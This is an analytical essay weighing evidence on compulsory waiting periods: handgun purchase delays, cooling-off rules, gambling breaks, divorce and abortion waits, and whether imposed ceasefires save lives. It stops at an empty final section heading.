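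A 17% fall is large for a rule that affects only new purchases. Guns & Ammo (2020), a shooting magazine, describes a 2018 study in *The Economic Journal* that found no consistent link between handgun delays and homicides. The study argues that many killers steal their guns or get them through private connections, so a wait at a gun shop does not stop them.

A surge in gun buying provided another test. Demand jumped across the United States for six months in 2012 and 2013, after Barack Obama's re-election and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) found that handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays, probably because fewer people there bought on impulse. Homicide rates in those states were 2% lower than if they had followed the trend in other states. The lower sales coincided mainly with fewer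 impulsive assaults, as the theory predicts.

The two homicide estimates measure different things. Most American homicides involve a gun, so a 17% fall in gun homicides would reduce all homicides by more than 8%, several times what Koenig and Schindler found. However, their figure includes only the extra effect of a delay during a rush to buy guns, not the homicides that delays were already preventing. A real effect smaller than 17% would fit both studies.

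The rush was partly early action, because many buyers expected stricter gun laws. It may have caused harm even in California, which already had a 10-day wait. *The impact of spikes in handgun acquisitions on firearm-related harms* estimates that the extra purchases led to about 290 more firearm injuries there over the following year, a rise of 4%. It found no effect on deaths, and the injury result depended on how the researchers grouped the purchases by date. A new waiting period should cause less of a rush than a ban would, since people know they can still buy a gun afterwards.

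### The evidence on suicide

Studies link waiting periods to lower rates of gun suicide, but their estimates of the reduction differ. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary of work by Arnold and Priestley published in 2025, reports a reduction of about 5%. A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* found that states with waiting periods had 13% lower rates of gun suicide, according to the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026).

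*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) estimates that adopting a waiting period reduces gun suicides by 12%, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. It uses newer difference-in-differences methods and county records from 1959 to 2019. Longer waits had larger effects, and gun suicides rose by 4.5% in states that repealed their laws.

Some of the paper's other results are harder to believe. After a repeal, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, almost three times as much as gun suicides did. Ending a waiting period for guns shouldn't do that, so something else was probably changing in those states. The paper also reports that gun suicides among white people fell by 37%, or 14.4 deaths per 100,000. That implies a starting rate of about 39 per 100,000, five times the rate implied for the whole population. White people make up most of the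 American population, so the two rates can't both be right. The paper's national estimate of 3,000 lives saved each year is also roughly what its overall effect would produce if waiting periods covered the whole country.

A wait could fail to save lives if people switched to another method. Luca and colleagues saw signs of partial switching in some versions of their calculation, while Hadah and colleagues found none after states adopted a wait. Guns account for a little over half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by a little under 3% if nobody switched. Arnold and Priestley found that total suicides fell by 2%, which suggests that most of the people whom the wait stopped from using a gun did not turn to another method.

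The same study also found another kind of displacement, across state lines. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Closer to the border, a person in crisis could drive to that state and buy a gun the same day.

Waiting periods are also limited because they affect only people who don't yet have a gun. *Handgun ownership and suicide in California* (2020), led by David Studdert, tracked 26.3 million adults for about 12 years, during which nearly 700,000 of them acquired their first handgun. The owners' risk of suicide was highest soon after the purchase, but 52% of their gun suicides came more than a year later. About one in seven came within a month of the purchase, a period that includes California's 10-day wait, according to STAT (2020). The wait did not prevent the suicides of those who died soon after collecting the gun, and Studdert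 took the early deaths as a sign that some people buy a gun intending to kill themselves.

*Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, reported moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. The fifth and final edition of RAND's review of the research covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). We Are The Mighty's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* reports that this edition still describes the evidence for waiting periods as moderate. That seems fair for suicide and perhaps slightly generous for homicide. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together and found that the effect of any single one was generally small and quite uncertain.

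### People who need protection now

The main objection to these laws is that people in danger also have to wait. Someone who has just left a violent partner, for example, may want a gun that night. If the partner kills them during the wait, and a gun would have saved them, the law has caused a death.

In a 2026 study cited by Giffords, Sonja Swanson and colleagues looked for such deaths among nearly a million Californians buying their first handgun. No buyer or person living with a buyer died by homicide during the 10-day wait. The records covered 2004 to 2021, according to a commentary quoted in GVPedia's *Research Rewind*.

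A million 10-day waits add up to only about 27,000 years. At 5 homicides per 100,000 people a year, close to California's average, the expected number of deaths among the buyers is one or two, and the chance of none is about one in four. The result therefore can't show that buyers were safer than other Californians, although it makes a risk three times the average very unlikely. The count itself matters more for judging the law, because it shows that the wait caused no deaths in this group, even if every buyer would have used a gun perfectly in self-defence.

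The study leaves out attacks that people survived, and people who never tried to buy a gun because of the wait. It is also unclear how much a gun would have protected them. *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (2022) followed 17.6 million adults who did not own a handgun and found that those who lived with an owner were more likely to die by homicide. Women bore most of the extra risk. Some of those households may have bought a gun because they were already in danger, which would make guns look more harmful than they are.

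A law can reduce this harm by making exceptions. In Minnesota, a police chief or sheriff can shorten the wait for a buyer who needs a gun because of a threat to their life or to someone in their household. New Mexico exempts people with a state licence to carry a concealed handgun, but the National Rifle Association is still challenging the state's seven-day wait in court. In November 2026 its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, reported that the state's attorney general had agreed to a preliminary injunction.

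### The right to cancel a purchase

A handgun waiting period delays the buyer from getting the gun, while the Cooling-Off Rule for doorstep sales gives the buyer three days after the sale to cancel. Loewenstein and colleagues say laws like the Cooling-Off Rule let buyers correct a mistake once their enthusiasm fades. They also see less reason for sellers to whip up enthusiasm if it only leads to expensive returns.

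However, buyers hardly ever cancel, according to a survey of American sellers that the law professor Jeff Sovern reported in 2014. Buyers may be happy with their purchases, or sellers may have stopped using high-pressure tactics because of the rule. But buyers may just as easily forget, feel embarrassed or never have understood that they could change their minds.

Projection bias is itself a reason to expect few cancellations. People value things more once they own them, but they underestimate by how much. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people looked at a coffee mug and predicted the lowest price they would accept for it if they owned it. When they later received the mug, they wanted significantly more than they had predicted. A customer who agrees to buy a vacuum cleaner because "I can always send it back" may likewise fail to foresee that, by the third day, sending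 it back will feel like losing something they own.

The right to cancel could then make a bad purchase more likely, because it removes a reason to say no at the door. Sellers can also change their behaviour in response. In a 2021 model by the economists Christian Michel and André Stenzel, this can leave buyers worse off than they were without the right. For instance, a seller might raise the price to cover the cost of returns, and buyers who keep the product would then pay for a right they didn't use. How often this happens in real doorstep sales is an open question.

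### Compulsory breaks from gambling

Some gambling rules force players to stop for a few minutes, on the theory that a break will interrupt a long losing session. In 2016 the psychologist Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues tested this with students playing blackjack on a computer. Some played without interruption, while others had to take a short or a longer break. The breaks increased their craving to keep playing, and the longer break increased it more. These were students in a laboratory, and craving is not the same as money lost, but the result undermines the assumption that any interruption calms people down.

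One explanation is that stopping someone in the middle of an activity doesn't remove the desire to finish it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar pattern in people being treated for heroin addiction. Patients who had not yet received that day's maintenance dose valued an extra dose, due five days later, almost twice as highly as patients who had just received theirs. The dose lowered the craving, but a forced break gives a blackjack player no such relief.

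Later research in Norway gives more encouraging results for longer breaks. The state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, interrupts customers who have been playing online for a long time. Niklas Hopfgartner and colleagues compared breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes and 15 minutes among these customers. After the 15-minute break, players stayed away for disproportionately longer before gambling again. At home, a customer can use 15 minutes to make dinner or go to bed, which the students in the laboratory could not do. But a longer absence prevents harm only if players don't gamble more later to make up for it, or gamble on another company's website during the break.

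### Why handgun waits do better

A 10-day wait for a handgun gives a crisis that began with a quarrel or a bad night time to pass while the buyer sleeps, goes to work and talks to other people. If the buyer forgets or loses interest, the purchase never happens. A three-day cancellation period for a vacuum cleaner also leaves time for the mood to fade, but the purchase stands unless the buyer cancels it.

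The harm an impulsive purchase could do matters even more. Suppose a waiting period changes the mind of only one buyer in 10,000. That would hardly justify the paperwork for vacuum cleaners, but for handguns it could save a life while only delaying the other 9,999 buyers by a few days, provided that very few of them needed a gun immediately.

That proviso limits how long the wait should be. Hadah and colleagues' results support longer waits, but an impulse is most likely to pass early in the wait, and each extra day also makes a threatened person wait longer. The balance also changes when the person waiting is already in a harmful situation, as may be true of someone seeking to divorce a violent spouse.

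## What happens when a waiting period keeps people in a harmful situation?

A waiting period for a divorce keeps someone in the marriage they are trying to leave, whereas a waiting period for a handgun only delays getting something they didn't have before. A month's delay is an irritation if the marriage is merely unhappy, but if it is violent, the danger continues every day and may grow once the other spouse knows about the decision to divorce.

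A waiting period for divorce can save a marriage only if someone might still change their mind. Suppose 1,000 couples apply to divorce, 100 of the marriages are violent, and a 30-day wait leads one couple in 20 to stay together, whether or not the marriage is violent. The other 950 couples divorce a month later, including 95 in violent marriages, so the wait adds a total of 2,850 days of marriage to a violent spouse. Five of the 50 couples who stay together are also in violent marriages, so counting all 50 as a benefit would overstate what the wait achieves.

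### Korean courts adopt a wait one by one

The best evidence on how many couples change their minds comes from South Korea. Before 2005, a couple who agreed to divorce could usually do so within a few hours. In March 2005 the Seoul Family Court, the country's largest divorce court, began making couples wait a week, and in 2006 it extended the wait to three weeks. Judges elsewhere decided for themselves whether to require a wait, and 46 of the 54 courts had one by May 2008. A national law then set the wait at three months for couples with minor children and one month for everyone else.

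*The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Jungmin Lee, 2013) estimates the effect of waiting periods by using the different dates on which courts introduced them. Final divorces fell significantly, but filings did not. An earlier draft, *Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010), puts the fall in final divorces at about 4.7%. It also reports that filings rose by about 4% in the two months before a court's wait began, so a few couples hurried to avoid it.

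If the wait had only made divorce more of a nuisance, fewer couples should have filed. Lee therefore concludes that some couples file on impulse and then change their minds, as projection bias would predict. In the draft, Lee also finds the largest effect in August, Korea's most uncomfortable month, and none in winter, and takes this as a sign of short tempers. But the monthly estimates are too imprecise to support firm conclusions, and the gap between August and January could easily be due to chance.

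Some of the fall in divorces was only delay. They dropped by about 11% in the month a court adopted the wait, when many couples who had filed could not yet finish. The drop shrank to about 4% over the next six months and 3% after that. Delay matters even more for the draft's most striking result, a 20% fall under the national law. The data end in December 2008, about six months after that law took effect, and parents who filed in the first week could not divorce until late September. Even if nobody had changed their mind, divorces among parents would have roughly halved over those six months.

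At a rate of 4.7%, about 21 couples wait for each one that stays married. If each couple waits three weeks, the total is more than a year. Whether the waiting period is worthwhile depends on what the other 20 couples go through and whether the couple who stayed married are better off. Court records don't show either. A couple may stay married because they made up, because one of them gave in, or because they never went back to finish the paperwork.

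### China's 30-day rule

China's waiting period for divorce took effect nationwide on 1 January 2021. It covers couples who agree to divorce and apply at a government registration office. For 30 days, either spouse can withdraw the application. The couple must then ask for the divorce certificate or the application lapses, according to Chambers' *Family Law 2026*, a guide for lawyers.

The government enacted the rule in May 2020, which gave couples seven months to divorce before it took effect. They filed for more than a million divorces in the last quarter of 2020, 13% more than a year earlier, as Chen and Wee (2021) reported in *China Tried to Slow Divorces by Making Couples Wait. Instead, They Rushed*. In Shanghai, filings rose by 53%. Registration offices ran out of appointments, and one engineer there paid a fixer $50 to watch the booking site for openings. Anyone in the rush who was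 undecided had less time to think than they would have had without the rule.

*Couples seeking divorce given some breathing space* (Cao, 2021) reports that 296,000 couples divorced in the first quarter of 2021, 72% fewer than in the previous quarter. Much of this fall came from couples who had divorced early to avoid the new waiting period and couples whose divorces were delayed by it. The last quarter of 2019 had about 935,000 divorces. If that was the normal level, the wait would have removed about 310,000 divorces from the quarter by preventing almost all of those in January, and the earlier rush had already brought forward up to 120,000. Together, these effects could explain about two-thirds of the gap between 935,000 and 296,000.

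Later years are a better guide. The table combines figures from *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (2024), Cheng's *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024* (2025), CGTN's *2025* (2026) and Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026). It leaves out divorces granted by courts.

| Period | Registered divorces in China |
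|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.04 million |
| 2022 | 2.10 million |
| 2023 | 2.59 million |
| 2024 | 2.62 million |
| 2025 | 2.74 million |
| January to September 2026 | 2.08 million |

The number is still far below its 2019 level, but it rose by about 30% between 2022 and 2025 while the rule stayed the same. In the first half of 2026 it was 4% higher than a year earlier, according to the counts in Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026). Something other than the rule must have contributed to the 2022 low, and the pandemic is an obvious candidate.

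The fall also began too early for the rule to explain all of it. Registered divorces dropped in 2020, when couples rushing to divorce before the rule took effect should have pushed them up. Marriages fell too, from 13.5 million in 2013 to 6.8 million in 2022, which left fewer recent marriages to break up.

*The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* nevertheless estimates that the rule prevents about 2.6 million divorces a year. That is more than the entire drop of 1.9 million from the 2019 peak to the 2022 low. The estimate uses seven years of data and no comparison group, so it depends heavily on assumptions about how many divorces there would have been without the rule. The paper also cites Wie and Kim's estimate of a lasting 9% fall in Korea. An effect between Lee's 4.7% and that 9% would explain only a small part of China's decline. The effect in China could be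 larger, though, because either spouse alone can stop the process there.

Some divorces also seem to have moved to the courts. China's 2019 divorce rate of 3.36 per 1,000 people implies about 4.7 million divorces, some 660,000 of them in court. In 2024 there were 3.51 million divorces, according to Lokmat Times' *China's tally of marriage registrations down in 2024* (2025), and about 890,000 of them were in court. Registered divorces therefore fell by 35%, but all divorces fell by only 25%. A spouse whose partner withdraws the application has little choice but to sue, so some of the rise in court cases probably comes from divorces that would otherwise have been registered.

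The rule may even discourage single people from marrying. In *Gendered reacculturation and marriage negotiation among single Chinese female returnees*, an interview study, one woman complained that the wait and the shortage of divorce appointments made marriage hard to leave. A few interviews can't show how many people it discourages.

### The dispute over American separation periods

Some American states make couples live apart for months before they can get a no-fault divorce, in which neither spouse has to prove wrongdoing. *Fifty Ways to Leave Your Lover*, a law review article opposing these requirements, lists things that separated couples may have to avoid, including shared meals and sleeping together. A couple who try living together again for a weekend could delay their divorce, so they have a reason not to attempt the reconciliation that the wait is supposed to encourage.

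Mostow (2025), in *How “Cooling Off” Periods Endanger The Vulnerable*, surveys the law in all 50 states and concludes that separation periods are both ineffective and harmful. According to Mostow, the laws do not correlate with lower divorce rates or measurably produce reconciliation. But a missing correlation is weak evidence that a law does nothing. States with long separation periods differ from other states in religion, income and age at marriage, and any of these differences could hide a small effect, especially one the size of Korea's.

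The case for harm is mostly inference. Mostow argues that separation periods don't fit current understanding of domestic abuse and child welfare, and that they may discourage couples from trying to reconcile. Both arguments are plausible. A victim who has to live apart for a year before divorcing needs to find and pay for somewhere to live, and stays married to the abuser throughout. But this only describes how a wait could do harm, not how often it does.

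William Doherty, a professor at the University of Minnesota, defends moderate waiting periods for divorce in an article for the Institute for Family Studies. He argues that usually only one spouse wants the divorce, and a quick one leaves the other little time to change and save the marriage. He adds that children also have an interest in a careful decision. Doherty and colleagues surveyed 2,484 divorcing parents, most of them near the end of the process. About one in four thought hard work could still save the marriage, and in about one in nine couples, both partners thought so.

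These answers show that many divorcing parents have doubts, but not that a longer wait would resolve them. Both partners had hope for the marriage in only about 11% of couples. In many others, one spouse wanted to try again and the other had decided to leave. If the spouse who had decided to leave was being abused, the time Doherty wants for repairing the marriage also gives the abuser time to threaten and pressure them.

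A wait can help even couples who still divorce. Doherty points out that they use the time to settle the terms of their separation. Cao describes a woman in Chengdu who was at first in a rage at her husband and his lover, and who consulted a lawyer about ten times during the 30-day wait. She divorced him, but said afterwards that the delay had let her end the marriage decently.

Doherty also writes that nobody has produced evidence that couples in states with waiting periods are worse off. The lack of evidence means little either way, because hardly anyone has measured violence during the wait.

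### What happens to violence when leaving gets easier

The closest causal studies look at laws that made divorce easier. In *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law*, Brassiolo (2011) examined a Spanish reform that abolished a compulsory one-year separation, comparing married couples with unmarried ones, whom the reform didn't affect. In the version published in 2016, the reform reduced violence among couples without children but increased it among those with children, possibly because parents had custody to fight over. The reform also let one spouse divorce without the other's consent and without proving fault, so the study can't isolate the effect of removing the wait.

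*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* compared American family violence surveys from the mid-1970s and mid-1980s and found that domestic violence fell by about a third in states that had begun letting one spouse end a marriage alone. The paper attributes this partly to a change in behavior within marriage, since a violent spouse now risks being left. In Rwanda, Sanin found that after a new law let women divorce violent husbands unilaterally, domestic violence fell in regions where the country's earlier conflict had been intense. Some of the decline came from violent marriages ending and some from deterrence in those that continued. The law also made domestic violence a crime, so divorce was only part of the legal change.

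On balance, these studies suggest that obstacles to leaving can increase violence, though the Spanish result for parents is an exception. They provide much less evidence about waits of a few weeks. A victim who can leave next month can threaten to leave far more credibly than one who needs the abuser's agreement, so a short wait should have a smaller effect on violence within marriage. It could still be serious for people in danger during those weeks. A study that matched police or hospital records to the dates of divorce applications could measure this directly.

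### Compulsory waits before an abortion

A pregnancy also continues during a compulsory wait for an abortion, and the delay can change which procedure is possible and what it costs. American states have used such waits for decades. Some let the patient receive the required information by phone or online before a single visit, while others require her to travel to the clinic twice.

In *Cooling off or Burdened?*, Myers (2021) used difference-in-differences to estimate separately the effects of abortion waiting periods that require two trips and short ones that do not. Two-trip waits increased second-trimester abortions by 19%, reduced abortions overall by 9% and increased births by 2%, according to *The burden of mandatory waiting periods for abortions*, a summary from IZA, the institute that published the paper. Short waits that did not require two trips had little effect.

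This contrast helps to separate the effect of reflection from the effect of inconvenience. If a day or two of thought changed many minds, abortions should also fall under one-trip rules. The summary instead points to practical obstacles. The typical patient is a mother on a low income who can't easily borrow money and is going through a disruptive event. A second trip can mean another day off work, another journey and more childcare. But longer waits also had large effects, so travel may not be the only obstacle.

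Patients' preferences fit this explanation. MedPage Today (2025) reported a survey of abortion patients in Ohio in 2023, when the state had a 24-hour wait. About 81% said they would have preferred to have everything done in one visit, and about 12% would not. Most of that 12% wanted time to be certain or to find the money. One of the researchers argued that without a compulsory wait, these patients would have come to the clinic later, once they were ready.

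People who disagree about the morality of abortion will disagree about whether a 9% reduction in abortions counts as harm or prevented harm, and no measurement can settle that. The rise in second-trimester abortions is a separate effect, since it includes patients who did not change their minds but had the procedure later.

### Do exemptions reach the people in danger?

An exemption could let people in danger skip the wait while keeping it for everyone else. Korean judges can shorten or waive the divorce wait in cases of domestic violence. How well this works depends on whether victims tell a judge and whether the judge believes them. *Divorce as Liberation from Violence* (Schäper, 2026) notes that two-thirds of female victims in Europe neither report the violence nor use support services. A waiver that required an earlier police report would therefore exclude most of the people it was meant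 for.

China's exemption can make the wait longer. A victim of violence can avoid the 30 days by suing for divorce, but judges dismissed 66% of divorce suits at the first hearing, according to a 2018 report by the country's highest court, cited by the Chinese news site Sixth Tone. *Sisyphus Goes to Divorce Court* (Michelson, 2022) reports that about a third of divorce petitions allege domestic violence and that judges have generally ignored these allegations. *Fight or Flight*, another chapter of the same book, describes cases in which courts failed to protect women and the violence escalated to serious assault or murder.

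Shen Jinjin told Chen and Wee that her husband was verbally abusive to her and her parents. She chose the 30-day wait because a lawsuit would have taken longer, then spent the month worrying that he would withdraw his consent. Xiaofang sued for divorce over repeated violence. China Digital Times reported that her husband killed her more than five months after the case opened. Her death set off a new public argument about the cooling-off period, although that period doesn't apply to lawsuits and the delay she faced came from the courts.

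Some reforms remove the need for an exemption. Maryland used to require couples to live in separate homes for 12 months before divorcing on grounds of separation, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The 2023 bills kept a six-month separation as one possible ground for divorce, according to UB Law Forum's *Not My Fault* (2023), although Mostow cites the state as an example of repeal. The bills also allowed divorce for irreconcilable differences, so a spouse no longer has to show separation or cruelty.

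Another approach is to make the wait safer. A 2002 German law lets courts order a violent partner out of a shared home and give the victim sole use of it for a time. Schäper found that divorces rose after the law took effect, which suggests that some victims had been staying because they had no safe way to leave. Such an order protects the victim during a waiting period even if the divorce comes no sooner.

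Where a compulsory wait remains, the Korean figures are a reason to grant exemptions easily. A couple wrongly exempted when neither is in danger lose roughly a one in 20 chance of changing their minds, and can marry again if they regret the divorce, whereas a victim wrongly refused an exemption may face weeks of violence. Easy exemptions could encourage false accusations, which might then affect a custody dispute. A court could limit that risk by shortening the wait on the basis of a simple statement and deciding at a separate hearing whether the abuse happened.

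## Do early or imposed ceasefires cost more lives in the long run?

None of the main studies shows that imposed ceasefires raise the total number of deaths. Outside powers impose a ceasefire to save lives immediately, but like a compulsory wait for a divorce, it holds people in a conflict they have not settled. Critics argue that the armies will use the time to rearm, so the war will last longer and kill more people than if the fighting had continued to its end. The evidence partly supports them, since ceasefires that come from diplomatic pressure alone break down more often. However, peace lasts longer where peacekeepers or a military threat back it.

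### Luttwak's case for letting wars finish

The best-known version of the criticism is *Give War a Chance* (1999), by the military strategist Edward Luttwak. Luttwak argued that war can bring peace when one side wins or both are exhausted, and that a ceasefire interrupts either process. It lets the armies rest, recruit and buy weapons, then resume fighting with more force. Even a ceasefire that holds can do harm, because the weaker side no longer fears defeat and has less reason to make the concessions that would settle the dispute.

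Luttwak's main examples are the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 and the wars in Croatia and Bosnia in the 1990s. He writes that the first might have ended within weeks if the UN Security Council had not ordered two ceasefires that let both sides recover. In the Balkans, each pause gave the armies time to train and equip more troops. Luttwak accepts that the superpowers had good reason to stop small wars during the Cold War, since these could have led to a nuclear war. Once that danger had receded, he saw few benefits to offset the harm.

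He also describes harm during the pause itself. In besieged Sarajevo, UN staff inspected outgoing flights to stop civilians from escaping, as required by a ceasefire agreement that the Bosnian Serbs habitually broke. Elsewhere, the sight of peacekeepers persuaded people to stay in places they should have fled.

These examples are less clear-cut than Luttwak suggests. During the first truce of 1948, which lasted about four weeks, Israel brought in weapons and enlarged its army more effectively than its opponents, and it went on to win. A truce that helps the eventual winner more than the loser could shorten the fighting. Luttwak also thought the Dayton accords, the 1995 agreement that ended the war in Bosnia, had stopped the fighting only briefly. Bosnia remained politically divided over the next three decades but did not go back to war.

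Exhaustion can also take a long time. Sri Lanka's civil war lasted about 26 years before the government won it in 2009. Luttwak's supporters could blame the truces along the way for its length, but testing that claim would require a long war without any truces, which is hard to find.

### What the two sides learn by fighting

Bargaining theory, which treats war as a form of negotiation, gives Luttwak's argument a firmer basis. Two enemies would both save lives and money by agreeing at the start to the terms the war would eventually produce. They can't do this while they disagree about who would win. Battles reduce that disagreement because both sides see the results.

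Suppose a government and a rebel army are fighting over territory worth 100 units. If the war goes on, the government expects to finish with 80 units and the rebels expect to finish with 50. Each also expects to suffer harm equal to 10 units from further fighting. The government will therefore refuse any deal that gives it less than 70, and the rebels will refuse any that gives them less than 40. Those demands add up to 110, so no division satisfies both.

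A month of defeats then lowers the rebels' expectations from 50 units to 30, and they would settle for 20. Any deal that gives the government between 70 and 80 units now leaves both sides better off than fighting. In general, a deal is possible when

Government's expected share + rebels' expected share − 100 ≤ combined cost of fighting

Before the defeats, the left-hand side is 30 and the right-hand side is 20. Afterwards, the left-hand side is only 10.

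A ceasefire imposed before that month leaves the two sides still disagreeing. If the outside powers also insist on an equal split, the rebels get 50 units and are content. The government also gets 50, but it believes a war would bring it 70, so it has a reason to attack. A diplomatic protest that reduces the value of war by 5 units wouldn't deter the government, because it would still expect 65. Foreign troops who lowered that value by 25 units would deter it, because it would then expect only 45. How outside powers back up a ceasefire can therefore matter as much as how early they impose it.

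The theory supports Luttwak only where the two sides learn from battles. In a long stalemate, they may learn very little from another month of shelling. Some wars also continue because rebels normally have to give up their weapons to make peace and can't be sure the government will then keep its promises. More fighting doesn't remove that fear unless one side wins, but an outside guarantor might.

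### Do ceasefires under outside pressure fail more often?

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, tested whether a ceasefire lasts longer when its terms match what both sides would expect from a new war. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they resulted from third-party pressure, and that they lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone the same way. Both findings fit the bargaining theory, since consistent battle outcomes make it easier for the two sides to agree on who would win.

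Sticher (2021) points out in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* that most research like this concerns wars between states. The results may not carry over to civil wars, because two states can stop fighting and each keep an army, while the two sides in a civil war have to agree on how to govern one country.

Selection is also a problem, because outside powers choose which wars to interfere in and may choose the ones that are hardest to stop. Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, tried to deal with this by matching ceasefires that came under pressure with similar ones that didn't, using a sample with start dates between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, military pressure was associated with longer peace, and economic pressure made no difference in the long run. Matching can't remove differences that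 nobody measured, but the pattern is what we would expect from the example of the 5-unit protest and the 25-unit troops. The term "imposed ceasefire" covers both of those cases, and Luttwak's warning seems to apply mainly to ceasefires imposed with little commitment, such as a diplomatic protest.

Mediation is usually gentler than imposing a ceasefire, although some mediators also offer money or make threats. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, studied mediation's effects in international crises from 1918 to 2001. According to Pospieszna and Schneider's (2011) summary, the risk of renewed conflict was lower for the first few years after a mediated crisis, but peace was more likely to break down in the long run. Beardsley argues that a mediator creates artificial reasons to sign, and that the agreement no longer suits the two sides once the mediator's influence fades and their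 demands change.

Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg reanalysed this evidence in *Sticks and carrots for peace* and reached a different conclusion. In their analysis, crises with heavy-handed mediation were followed by substantially more stability than crises without a mediator. The advantage weakened over time and was no longer statistically significant after several years, but it didn't turn into a disadvantage. Gentler mediation made no apparent difference.

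The dispute is partly about what to count. Take 100 invented truces with a mediator and 100 without one:

| | With a mediator | Without a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Fail in the first five years | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Fail in the next five years | 30 of 90 (33%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Still holding after ten years | 60 | 45 |

More of the mediated truces than the unmediated ones are still holding after ten years, although the mediated truces' higher failure rate in the second five years looks like long-term harm. Those late failures could be partly due to mediators having kept some fragile truces from collapsing in the first five years, when similar truces without a mediator collapsed. In a reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley agreed that counting the surviving truces shows the trade-off more clearly than comparing failure rates at each point in time.

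### How civil wars end, and how often they restart

If Luttwak is right, peace should last longest after one side wins. Toft (2010) tested this in *Ending Civil Wars* with data on civil wars since 1940 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

| How the war ended | Number of wars | Restarted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory by either side | 81 | 10 | 12% |
| Victory by the government | 48 | 8 | 17% |
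| Victory by the rebels | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Toft then controlled for how deadly and intense each war was, and whether it was about territory or ethnic and religious identity. Victory lowered the chance of another war by 24 percentage points compared with all other endings, and a negotiated settlement raised it by 27. The result for ceasefires passed only the most lenient of Toft's tests, which isn't surprising with 13 cases.

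The table is also a poor test of Luttwak's claims about short truces. Toft treats a war as over only after five years without violence. A truce that collapsed after a month would count as part of a continuing war, so the table includes only ceasefires that held for at least five years. Toft also points out that Luttwak's theory gives no reason why peace should last longer after a rebel victory than after a government one.

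Even if a victory makes peace more likely to last, it doesn't necessarily save lives, because the rest of the war has to be fought first. Suppose the gap in the table is entirely due to how the wars ended, and that a new war would kill 100,000 people. Stopping at a ceasefire instead of fighting on to victory would then raise the chance of that war by about 18 percentage points, adding about 18,000 expected deaths. Fighting on would save lives only if it could produce a victory with fewer than 18,000 further deaths, which might be possible in a war that is nearly over but probably not in an even contest.

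Toft compares death tolls and concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim that negotiated settlements save lives, but the comparison doesn't show that they increase deaths either. Wars that ended in a settlement killed an average of about 145,000 people, compared with 118,000 for wars that ended in victory, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Battle deaths were lower in wars that ended in a settlement, but that could also be chance. Total deaths as a share of the population were about twice as high in those wars, but even this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

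The clearest difference was in length, with wars that ended in a settlement lasting 173 months on average, including any renewed fighting, and wars that ended in victory lasting 66. Dividing average deaths by average length gives about 840 deaths a month for wars that ended in a settlement and 1,800 for those that ended in victory. Settlements may have prolonged some of these wars, but it is at least as likely that wars nobody could win continued until the two sides had to negotiate.

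*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) found that, after wars between states from 1914 to 2001, peace lasted longer when the war ended with a foreign power replacing a government. This finding also supports the case for decisive endings. The effect wore off over time if the foreign power installed a puppet government, but not if it installed a democracy. Like Toft's restart rates, the result leaves out deaths in the fighting needed to overthrow the government.

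### Peacekeepers as an alternative to victory

The political scientist Page Fortna offers the main reply to Luttwak. She argues that if a ceasefire is fragile because each side could gain from breaking it, outsiders can make breaking it less worthwhile. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace*, she compared how long peace lasted after civil wars with and without peacekeepers, and tried to adjust for the fact that the UN and other organisations don't send them at random.

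Of the 115 civil wars in the study, 41 were followed by a peacekeeping mission. Peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by more than 55%, according to GSDRC's summary, *Does peacekeeping keep peace*. The estimated reductions were largest for observers (81%) and traditional missions (86%), which are usually small and lightly armed. Missions with the power to enforce peace cut the risk by just under half. But only one of the estimates by mission type was statistically significant, so the ranking may not be reliable. Fighters who agree to let observers in may also already be more serious about peace.

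In a later book, Fortna examined 60 civil wars that had negotiated or imposed ceasefires. UN peacekeepers reduced the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50% to 80%, according to Columbia Magazine's *Pay for Peace*. If a 55% reduction applied to Toft's restart rate for ceasefires, it would fall from 31% to 14%, close to the 12% for victories. This is only a rough guide because the two researchers used different lists of wars, but it suggests that peacekeepers could achieve much of what Luttwak wants from victory without the extra fighting.

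It is less clear whether the wording of an agreement matters. Sticher credits Fortna and others with showing that third-party guarantees are effective. But Lo and colleagues expanded Fortna's data on wars between states and found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. A strong agreement may mostly be a sign that both sides already wanted peace.

Luttwak's claim that outsiders can freeze a conflict has stronger support. Greig and Diehl studied civil wars and long-running rivalries and found that the presence of peacekeepers discouraged diplomatic efforts to reach a settlement. In Korea, the most famous frozen conflict, the 1953 armistice ended the fighting, but no peace treaty has followed. The standoff has been dangerous and expensive, but it has killed far fewer people than the war did.

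### What happens on the day a ceasefire starts

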